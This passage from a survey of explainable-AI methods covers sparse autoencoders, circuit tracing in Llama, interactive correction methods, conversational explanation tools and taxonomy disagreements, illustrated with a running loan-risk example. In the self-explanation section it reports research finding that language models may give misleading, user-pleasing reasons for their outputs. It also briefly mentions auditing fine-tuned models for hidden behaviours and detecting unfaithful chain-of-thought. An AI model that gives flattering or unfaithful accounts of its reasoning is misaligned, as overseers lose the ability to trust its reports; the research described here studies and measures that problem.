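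SAEs seem most useful when nobody knows what to look for. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts the analyst had not considered.

### Changing an activation

Researchers test whether a network uses an activation by changing the activation and observing the output. They can remove it (ablation), strengthen or weaken it (steering), or replace it with its value from another input (patching). Setting the loan network's unit to 0 for the applicant with both problems lowers the predicted risk from 70% to 30%, so the unit contributes 40 percentage points to this prediction.

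Setting the unit to 1 for an applicant with neither problem gives a risk of 50%, which the network never predicts for a real applicant. To address such cases, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered the kinds of altered states those interventions create. A common compromise is to replace an activation with its average over many inputs instead of with zero.

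Interventions on SAE features need another precaution, because the reconstruction is never perfect. With a strength of 0.95 for Hebrew, the activations (0.6, 0.8) become (0.57, 0.76) even if the analyst edits nothing. The remedy is to add only the effect of the edit to the original activations:

new h = h + (decoded features after the edit − decoded features before it)

A successful intervention can mislead if it activates a route that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example of this by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose neuron A records high debt but has no effect on the output, while neuron B affects the output but is always 0 without patching. An analyst tests the direction that gives A and B equal weight. Patching along this direction from a case where (A, B) is (1, 0) into a case where it is (0, 0) produces (½, ½), and the output changes because B is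 now active. The analyst could easily mistake this for evidence that the network uses the direction to carry information about debt to the output.

The opposite error can occur when two neurons do the same job. If the next layer uses whichever activation is larger, removing either neuron changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary even though the network needs one of them.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

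A circuit is a part of the network that performs a particular task, together with the connections between its units. An attribution graph shows such connections for one input, with nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of an arrow as

strength = (activation of the source) × (its linear influence on the target)

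For the applicant with both problems, the loan network's graph has an arrow of strength 20 from the missed payment to the output and another of strength 40 from the unit to the output. The missed payment and the debt each have an arrow of strength 1 to the unit.

In a language model, the influences are linear only if the analyst holds the non-linear parts fixed at their values for the current input. For many graphs, analysts also replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a block's output from its input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses the model's own neurons instead, which avoids training a second network.

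They tested circuits on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The metric m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. They measured how much of the gap survives when everything outside the circuit takes its average value:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(everything averaged)] / [m(whole model) − m(everything averaged)]

Completeness uses the same formula but replaces the circuit's values with their averages and keeps the rest of the model unchanged, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. For the loan applicant, m can be the predicted risk. If the circuit contains only the unit, the missed payment's direct contribution becomes its average of 10, and the risk is 10 + 10 + 40 = 60. If everything is averaged, the risk is 36. Faithfulness is therefore (60 − 36)/(70 − 36) = 0.71, and completeness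 is 0.29 because the missed payment's direct effect lies outside the circuit.

For Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Taking activations from inside the MLP blocks, instead of from their outputs, made circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing Integrated Gradients with a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, also improved the results. With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features.

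Connections were harder to simplify than neurons. It took about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Subject-verb agreement is also an easy case, because the sentences are short and built from templates, and there are only two possible answers.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question never mentions Texas, so the answer seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

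They started from the scores of the five most likely next tokens and worked backwards, keeping neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons. They then used automatically written descriptions to choose 23, which they sorted into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (numbered from 0) | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Houston and other places in Texas |
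| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | states and statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | capitals, including Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | contexts that call for a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | among other things, words ending in "un" |

The graph runs roughly from the words of the question to Texas, then to neurons that promote a capital, and then to neurons that promote "Austin". To test this account, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any other group except "state" also altered the top answer as expected.

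They then tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value changed the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

This is good evidence that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence for the complete graph. People selected 23 of the 257 neurons (about 9%), and one of the two "Dallas" neurons is mainly about Houston. The lack of an effect from the "state" group could mean that other neurons serve the same function, or that the group is less important than it appears in the graph. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and the descriptions.

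### Should researchers try to reverse-engineer a whole network?

The original case for full reverse engineering was about safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that early researchers hoped to read a transformer as a programmer reads a decompiled program, which would let them explain harmful behaviour and perhaps anticipate it. Tests of a model's outputs can't offer this, because they cover only the situations somebody thought to test.

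Asking a model to explain itself is not a substitute for examining its internal representations. Anthropic said in July 2026 that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations and that a much larger amount of automatic processing happens beneath them, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. A model's written explanation could therefore miss most of the computation even if it were honest.

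Recent work on neurons has made the goal look more realistic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages where a neuron fires from random text. It was 95% accurate, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron, but the test covered only strong activations.

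inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Larger models are sparser in relative terms, yet there is more to read.

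A small increase in loss can mean a considerable drop in ability, so percentages of loss need careful reading. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model typically made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer methods may reduce performance less.

Understanding most neurons also does not mean understanding most computations. If a computation passed through ten neurons and each had an independent 90% chance of being readable, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten were readable. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. That figure is not comparable to a percentage of readable neurons, because describing when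 a neuron is active is much easier than explaining everything it helps to compute.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up full reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explained that the team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and use experiments to measure progress. This approach gives earlier results and makes failures easier to notice, but a method can do well on a chosen task without revealing a problem nobody has thought of.

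A partial understanding of neurons is already useful, even if a complete account never becomes possible. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models and could be used to steer a model about as well as trained methods. At detecting harmful text, neurons were better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

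### How much carries over to another model?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc and model-specific. None of these methods would work on the bank's decision tree, because it has no activations. But a procedure used on one neural network may also work on another, even when the results from the first do not hold for the second.

| Method | What it needs | What a new model requires |
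|---|---|---|
| Probe | activations and labelled examples | a new classifier, with the same examples |
| TCAV | activations, gradients and examples of a concept | new directions, with the same examples |
| SAE | a large collection of activations | a new dictionary and new descriptions |
| Intervention | the ability to change activations | a new choice of what to change |
| Neuron circuit | activations, gradients and rules for non-linear parts | new graphs, and new rules if the parts differ |

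Probing works the same way on almost any network, as long as an analyst can record a layer's activations. It therefore belongs to Schwalbe and Finzel's intermediate group of methods, which need some internal outputs but not the full design. Circuit tracing depends more on the architecture. For example, Arora and colleagues needed separate rules for attention, normalisation and the non-linear function in Llama's MLP blocks.

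SAEs can in principle be trained on any model, but training them for a new one takes a lot of computation. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train an SAE for a single layer. At that rate, covering all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take 13 days, not including the time needed to describe the features. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no such training, but their descriptions still apply only to that model. Fine-tuned versions of a model are a partial exception, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from the original training.

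*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs from language models to models that generate images. To test the graphs, the study removed one source at a time and compared the actual effects with the graph's predictions. The median rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 on three models, so the graphs captured much of the ordering but far from all of it. The study gives times for two models, and on the slower one a graph took 46 minutes on average.

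Specific findings about one network would also apply to others if networks developed similar features and circuits, an idea called the universality hypothesis. The Dallas example offers some support, since earlier research had used transcoders to find the same six groups in a different model. But Arora and colleagues already knew about those groups when they chose their 23 neurons, which made a match more likely.

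## Interactive methods: explanations that people can answer

Suppose an expert at the bank reads an explanation of the loan model and decides that the model must not use debt. If the explanation is static, this decision has no effect. In an interactive method, the system explains a prediction, a person responds, and the model or the explanation changes as a result. The person might edit the model directly, ask a further question, or correct the explanation so that a learning algorithm can adjust the model. What-if tools leave the model unchanged and are usually classified as visual analytics.

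### Correcting a model through its explanation

Some mistakes can't be detected from the data alone. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model which learned that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of returning to hospital. The records showed this pattern because patients with asthma had received better care. More records of the same kind would have shown the same pattern, but a doctor who saw an explanation could have objected.

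Users can correct a model most easily if the explanation shows the model's actual parameters. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe a two-way exchange between user and model, which they call explanatory debugging. They want explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming people. They also want users to be able to act on an explanation, see what each correction changes, and undo corrections.

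Their program EluciDebug sorts messages into two topics with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies a topic's share of the messages by the probability of each word under that topic. It estimates these probabilities as

probability of a word = (p + the word's occurrences in the topic) / (sum of the same quantity over all words)

where p is normally 1 for every word. Users see a bar for each word and can drag it up, which raises p. For example, suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 100 times in the hockey messages, and two of these occurrences are "ice". The probability of "ice" is then 3/110, or 2.7%. If a user raises its p to 5, the probability becomes 7/114, or 6.1%, and messages containing "ice" are more likely to end up in the hockey folder.

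Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people 30 minutes to improve a classifier for hockey and baseball messages that had started with ten labelled examples. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. The EluciDebug group labelled fewer messages (47 on average, against 182) but produced better classifiers. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group.

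The EluciDebug group also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. This may overstate the difference in understanding, because they could see a chart of important words during the test and the other group could not. Their advantage in F1 also depended on the classifier using only a few words. When it could use every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages had the higher F1, 0.94 to 0.87. Correcting explanations therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce.

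A neural network has no word bars to drag, so a correction has to reach it through training. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call their version explanatory interactive learning. Their method, CAIPI, repeats these steps:

1. Pick an unlabelled case that would be informative, often one the model is unsure about.
2. Predict its category and explain the prediction with LIME.
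3. Ask a person to check both. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If it is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks the features that should not have mattered.
4. Make copies of the case that keep the label but have different values for the marked features.
5. Add the case and its copies to the training data, and retrain the model.

The copies weaken the link between the marked features and the label. Suppose the expert marks debt as irrelevant for every loan applicant, and CAIPI adds one copy of each applicant, with high or low debt chosen at random. For applicants with a missed payment, the effect of debt on the predicted risk falls from 40 points to 14, or to 4 with five copies each.

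Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the category in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test images correctly, and adding one copy per training image raised this to 82%. No person took part. The researchers assumed somebody had marked the patch correctly in every image, and real corrections would be less complete.

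One study tested how explanations affect trust by having 17 students watch a model learn to classify tiny images. The model's predictions were the same in all three sessions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the model had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations gradually came to match the rule, and fell to 12% when they did not. The explanations therefore moved trust in the right direction, but the students never had to correct one.

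### Penalising reliance on a feature

Ross and colleagues put the person's objection into the training objective. Someone marks which features should not matter for which cases, and training minimises

loss = −Σ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σ [A(n, d) × slope(n, d)]² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual prediction error, where pₙₖ is the predicted probability that case n belongs to category k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. In the middle term, A(n, d) is 1 if the person has ruled out feature d for case n, and 0 otherwise. The slope is the gradient of Σₖ log pₙₖ with respect to feature d. The last term keeps the network's weights θᵢ small.

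A larger λ₁ penalizes reliance on a forbidden feature more heavily. Analysts usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but that data would contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues instead recommend making the first two terms about equally large.

For the loan model, we can use the squared error and the slope of the risk itself. Among applicants with a missed payment, 80% have high debt, so debt has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the penalty has weight λ, the effect of debt that minimises the loss is

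effect of debt = 40 × 0.16 / (0.16 + λ)

The table compares this with CAIPI's copies. Applicants without a missed payment stay at 10% throughout.

| Correction | Missed payment only | Both problems | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| One random copy of each applicant | 53% | 67% | 14 |
| Five random copies | 60% | 64% | 4 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.16 | 46% | 66% | 20 |
| Penalty with λ = 1.44 | 59% | 63% | 4 |
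| Debt left out entirely | 62% | 62% | 0 |

Ross and colleagues' main test used handwritten digits with a grey patch like the one in the clothing pictures. Their network classified 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without patches. Penalising the network for relying on the patches brought accuracy back to about 96%. In a simpler task with two equally good rules, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included marked images.

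The same penalty can help when nobody knows which features to rule out. The analyst trains a network, then trains another with a penalty on the features to which the first was most sensitive. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that rely on different features. For the digits, one repetition was enough to overcome the misleading patches without anyone pointing them out.

The penalty controls the slope only at the training cases. A network could be flat at both low and high debt but rise steeply in between, and the penalty would then be zero even though debt still changed the prediction. With two categories, the summed slope is also zero wherever the network gives each a probability of 50%, so the penalty misses cases on the boundary. CAIPI's copies avoid these problems by testing the change from one value to another, but someone has to decide which replacement values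 make sense.

### When a missed payment stands in for debt

Leaving debt out entirely seems to be exactly what the expert asked for. The most accurate model that uses only missed payments is the one-test tree, which predicts 10% for applicants without one and 62% for the rest. A missed payment now adds 52 points:

52 = 20 + 0.8 × 40

The missed payment itself adds 20 of these points. The other 32 arise because most people who have missed a payment also have high debt. The model no longer uses the debt field, but the missed payment now carries much of the same information.

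This raises the predicted risk for applicants with a missed payment and low debt from 30% to 62%. If the bank refuses everyone above 50%, it now refuses this group, a tenth of all applicants, as well as everyone it refused before. An expert who wanted to stop the bank from holding debt against people would instead have made it refuse more applicants, all of them with low debt.

Explanations of the corrected model may not show this. For the applicant with both problems, the marginal Shapley value of debt is now zero, so the correction appears to have worked. But the conditional value is still 7.8 points, because high debt makes a missed payment more likely. The expert would learn more from a list of applicants whose decision changed. EluciDebug has a similar feature that highlights every message whose predicted topic changed after the user's last action.

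### Editing a model directly

If the bank stores its rule as a formula, the expert can change it without retraining. But the expert could remove debt from the formula in more than one way.

| Edit | No missed payment | Missed payment | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the model without debt | 10% | 62% | 36% |
| Average over the debts of all applicants | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Delete the term 40MD | 10% | 30% | 20% |

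Deleting the term removes all influence of debt, including what a missed payment would reveal about it. The bank would then underestimate its losses, because the average predicted risk falls from 36% to 20%. Refitting the model after the deletion keeps the average right but lets the model use the missed payment as a proxy for debt. The expert has to decide whether to stop the model from using the debt field or to stop debt from affecting anybody's prediction.

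Editing is harder when the readable model is only a surrogate for an opaque one. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) identifies the problem of translating changes to the surrogate back into the original model. For instance, setting the debt coefficient to zero in the linear surrogate 6 + 40M + 20D would not change the bank's own model.

*InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) lets users adjust the surrogate itself. It finds visual concepts in images, such as "television stand", and trains linear models on them to imitate an image classifier. If the classifier often misses television monitors, the user can increase the influence of television stands on that class in the surrogate. The system then fine-tunes the surrogate with this change as a constraint and shows the new accuracy. A company could replace the original classifier with the improved surrogate, but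 it would then be using a different model from the one it set out to explain.

Most visual tools for machine learning let people change something. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 184 papers from ten years of the main visualization conference and recorded what users did with each tool.

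| What the papers report | Share |
|---|---|
| Users changed something within the tool | 60.3% |
| Users took no action | 15.2% |
| Users made changes outside the tool, for example in code | 12.5% |
| The researchers only envisioned changes | 12.0% |

When people used these tools to steer a model's development, they most often adjusted training settings, followed by choosing or changing features, selecting cases and editing data. Correcting explanations is therefore only a small part of how people add their knowledge to a model. We can't tell from a count of reported actions whether they improved the models, although Xing and colleagues see "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of such tools.

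Interactive methods could also do harm. In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues asked 27 machine-learning practitioners and developers about visualization. One concern was that people who steer training by eye may "fish" for the results they want, which would undermine the model's statistical validity. An expert who keeps correcting the loan model until its explanations look sensible may end up with a model that matches the expert's beliefs better than it predicts defaults.

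### Asking a model questions

In a conversation, the person's response usually changes the explanation but not the model being explained. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that answers typed questions about any classifier for tabular data. A language model translates the question into a small query language, a program runs the query, and the system puts the results into prewritten sentences. Because the language model doesn't write the answer, it can't introduce made-up numbers.

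For the loan model, someone might ask what would happen to people with a missed payment if their debt were low. The system would select the applicants with a missed payment, set their debt to low and run the model, which gives 30% for all of them. If the person then asked, "And what if it were high?", the system would reuse the filter from the first question and set debt to high, which gives 70%.

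When a question calls for feature importance, TalkToModel also chooses the method. It runs LIME with four kernel widths as well as KernelSHAP, adds noise to the features each one ranks highest, and picks the explanation for which the noise changes the prediction most. Users don't have to choose a method themselves, which few could do well, but they aren't shown that another method might have ranked the features differently.

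The weak point is translating questions into queries. The best language model produced exactly the right query for 64% to 77% of the test questions, depending on the dataset, and for only 24% to 51% of those that combined operations in ways not covered in training. If a wrong query still runs, the user gets a correct answer to a different question.

Even so, people did well with TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answer ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. Each participant used TalkToModel for half of the questions and a standard dashboard for the other half.

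| Result | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 75% | 86% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66% | 92% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 74% | 94% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 63% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

These questions asked for facts about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient, not whether the model was right. He and colleagues tested that in their loan experiment. Besides the dashboard and the GPT-4 assistant, they tried a simpler chat interface in which people chose questions from buttons and menus. Another version also compared the AI's reasons with the three features the participant had considered most important, to encourage people to think more critically.

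| Group | Accepted the AI's correction when wrong | Kept their answer when right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Simple chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat that compared reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% |

As with the dashboard, people relied too heavily on the AI with every chat interface, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Comparing reasons did not solve the problem. According to the abstract, the chat interface led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the difference was not statistically significant. A conversation may help people find out what a model does, but it doesn't give a layperson an independent reason to think the model is wrong.

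People can also correct a model in words. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (2021) presents a system in which users comment directly on the model's stated beliefs. Earlier systems typically turned such feedback into structured editing commands. With either approach, the loan expert's instruction "debt must not count" would still not specify which of the three edits to make.

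### Can a language model explain itself?

If the model being explained is a language model, a person can ask it for its reasons. The answer may sound convincing without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model produced its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can influence the model's decision, and that models may give misleading reasons because they tend to please the user.

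One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do next. If a model's explanation for refusing an applicant is high debt combined with a missed payment, a reader should expect the model to accept a similar applicant with low debt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other AI models as the readers and compared their predictions with and without the explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictions that the readers would otherwise have got wrong.

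In another test, researchers ask a model how to edit an input so that its answer would change, then run the model on the edited version. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the evidence that people considered important.

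A successful edit still reveals little about how the model reached its original answer. With a cut-off of 50%, the bank would accept the applicant who has both a missed payment and debt if either problem were removed. A model could therefore pass the test by naming only the missed payment, even though removing the debt would also have changed the decision.

The two studies also differ on whether larger models give better explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, but proprietary models showed no clear trend. The gain may level off once a model is reasonably capable. A rise of 12 points per doubling could not continue for long anyway, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

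Models seem less reliable when they describe their own state, for example by saying "I'm uncertain". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) changed the wording around a model while keeping its functional state the same, and the model's reports about itself still changed. The more positive results concern explanations of decisions, so this finding does not contradict them. A model could be fairly good at naming the facts that would change its answer and still be poor at reporting its confidence.

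Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate interactive explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

An interactive method depends on people understanding an explanation well enough to respond to it, yet most research on explanations does not test whether people understand them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested a method on people.

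The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search missed any paper that described its study in other words or only in the main text. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated their methods with users. Papers at those conferences may not be typical of the field, so a figure between 1% and 20% seems plausible.

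The quality of the studies is also a problem. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, and others compared its explanations with obviously bad ones. Many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies could not be reproduced and did not discuss their limitations.

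Evidence about interaction is even scarcer, because explanations are still usually static, even in research with users (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*). Where people can interact, they most often ask for clarification or simulate a change, and neither requires the model to learn from them.

### A class of method or a way of using one?

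Schwalbe and Finzel treat interactivity as a property that any explanation can have. On this view, an interactive method is an ordinary explanation method used in a loop with a person. The design of CAIPI and TalkToModel supports this view. CAIPI works with any method that explains single predictions, and TalkToModel answers questions with LIME and KernelSHAP, which other people use for static charts.

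In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) instead treat the combination of explanation and feedback as a separate research area. They group the methods by purpose, such as learning a new model or debugging an old one, and by how they organise the interaction. This separation also makes sense, because a system that learns from corrections needs a rule for turning them into changes, which a static explanation lacks.

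The first view seems sufficient for conversations that don't change the model. TalkToModel makes existing explanations easier to access, and much of what it does would count as what-if probing if the user clicked instead of typing. The second view fits corrections better. Even if the bank's expert saw the same LIME explanation and made the same objection every time, the predicted risk for an applicant with a missed payment and low debt could range from 30% to 62%, depending on how the system carried out the correction.

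## Why published taxonomies classify the same method differently

Taxonomies disagree about how to label interactive methods and also much simpler ones, including LIME. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss a taxonomy. The only distinctions the papers had in common were timing (by design or after training), access (model-agnostic or model-specific) and scope (local or global).

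### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith found that the authors sorted methods in four ways:

| Basis for sorting | Papers | Examples of classes | Who might find it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the method works | 1 | altering inputs, using the model's structure | people developing new methods |
| What it returns | 1 | feature importance, surrogate models, examples | people choosing a method for an application |
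| Several separate dimensions | 5 | timing, access, scope, output format | people who want an overview of the field |
| A mixture of these | 4 | simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | newcomers |

Samek and Müller sorted methods by how they work. One of their classes is "meta-explanation", which combines explanations from other methods. McDermid and colleagues sorted methods mostly by their results. Vilone and Longo used separate dimensions and paid particular attention to output format, since numbers may suit experts better than laypeople.

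The mixed taxonomies, such as those of Angelov and colleagues and of Belle and Papantonis, first divide methods by timing and access, and then use classes such as "visual explanation" and "local explanation". Speith recommends them to newcomers because they cover many methods, but also warns readers to treat them with caution, which is hard for newcomers because they are the least able to notice the problems.

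### Conflicting labels

These are some of the labels that Speith collected. A dash means that the paper did not classify the method.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | simplification | feature importance (perturbation) | surrogate |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance (perturbation) | use of structure |
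| Integrated Gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance (gradient) | local perturbation |
| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation |
| Counterfactuals | – | local explanation | example | – |

LIME can correctly be classified as a surrogate method, because it builds a simple model, or as a feature-importance method, because it reports the importance of each feature. A third label, "simplification", is another name for using a surrogate.

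Counterfactuals can correctly be labeled both "local" and "example" because the two labels describe different properties. The statement "With low debt, the predicted risk would have been 30%" is local because it concerns one applicant, and it is an example because it describes another possible applicant. Similarly, TCAV explains a network in terms of concepts. It also combines results from many images into one score, which may be why Samek and Müller called it a meta-explanation.

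The conflict over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is more serious. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under use of structure. Both sets of labels are meant to describe how the methods work. They probably differ because each method fits both of the labels it was given. Integrated Gradients calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on two inputs and passes the differences back through the network's layers.

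### Are the basic terms sound?

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and concluded that every one was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys disagreed about four of them. Most surveys called LIME local, for example, but one called it both local and global. An analyst can average LIME's explanations over many cases, but can do the same with any local method, so Søgaard sees no reason to give LIME both labels.

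Søgaard tested each taxonomy against a difficult case. One taxonomy had a "pre-model" class for methods that analyse data before anyone trains a model. Such methods cannot be local or global explanations of a model, because there is no model yet. Another taxonomy separated perturbation from simplification and put LIME under simplification, although LIME fits its simple model to perturbed inputs.

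Søgaard also criticises the term "post-hoc", which most of the taxonomies use. For a local method it means "after the prediction", but for a global method it means "after training". A network calculates attention weights while making a prediction, so they are not post-hoc in the first sense, but they normally are in the second, because an analyst reads them after training. Innani and colleagues class them as intrinsic because they are part of the model's own computation.

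Authors could remove this ambiguity by always using "post-hoc" to mean "after training", but some cases would still be borderline. Søgaard asks how to classify a probe trained together with the network during the last round of training. Some methods also use saved versions of a network from several stages of training, so they don't clearly belong before or after training.

The objection that "model-specific" shifts in meaning as models change is a good one if "model-agnostic" means "works on the usual models". A method might work on every model now in use but not on every possible model. For example, someone who works only with neural networks could think of gradients as a general tool, although they don't work on a standard decision tree. The objection is much weaker if "model-agnostic" means "needs only inputs and outputs", because a new kind of model does not change what an existing method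 needs. A language model's explanation of itself is an awkward case even under this definition, because it requires only text in and text out, but most other models cannot give one.

### Søgaard's replacement

Søgaard proposes a taxonomy for neural networks only, with two dimensions. A method is global if it fits parameters by minimising an objective on a sample of data, and otherwise local. It is backward if it passes gradients or similar quantities from the output back through the network, and otherwise forward. Søgaard doesn't classify methods by the form of their explanations, because one method can often present its results as numbers, rules or pictures.

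Strict definitions make it possible to prove things about whole classes, which a list of labels does not. They also make the taxonomy easy to test:

| Method | Fits parameters? | Backward pass? | Class by the definitions | Søgaard's own placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | no | yes | local, backward | local, backward |
| Probe | yes | no | global, forward | global, forward |
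| LIME | yes | no | global, forward | local, forward |
| TCAV | yes | yes | global, backward | global, forward |

Søgaard's placements of two of these four methods conflict with the definitions. TCAV needs only forward passes to find the direction of a concept, but its score uses gradients. LIME fits a linear model, which Søgaard gives as an example of the fitting that makes a method global. One could defend calling LIME local because global methods typically need a representative sample, whereas LIME needs only one case and makes its own variants, but this defense makes the sample the deciding factor instead of the fitting.

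Whether LIME is classed as local also affects one of Søgaard's results, that local methods cannot be unfaithful because they read quantities off the network and don't try to imitate it. The result is wrong if LIME is local, because LIME does try to imitate the model, and Koriche and colleagues showed that it can fail to reproduce even the prediction it is explaining.

If we take the definitions literally, Shapley values are a counterexample to another result, that methods in different classes can never be equivalent. An analyst can calculate the loan applicant's marginal values, 22 and 12, directly from the four coalitions. This involves no fitting, so the method is local. KernelSHAP with every coalition always gives the same values, but it is global because it gets them by fitting a regression.

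### What causes the conflicts

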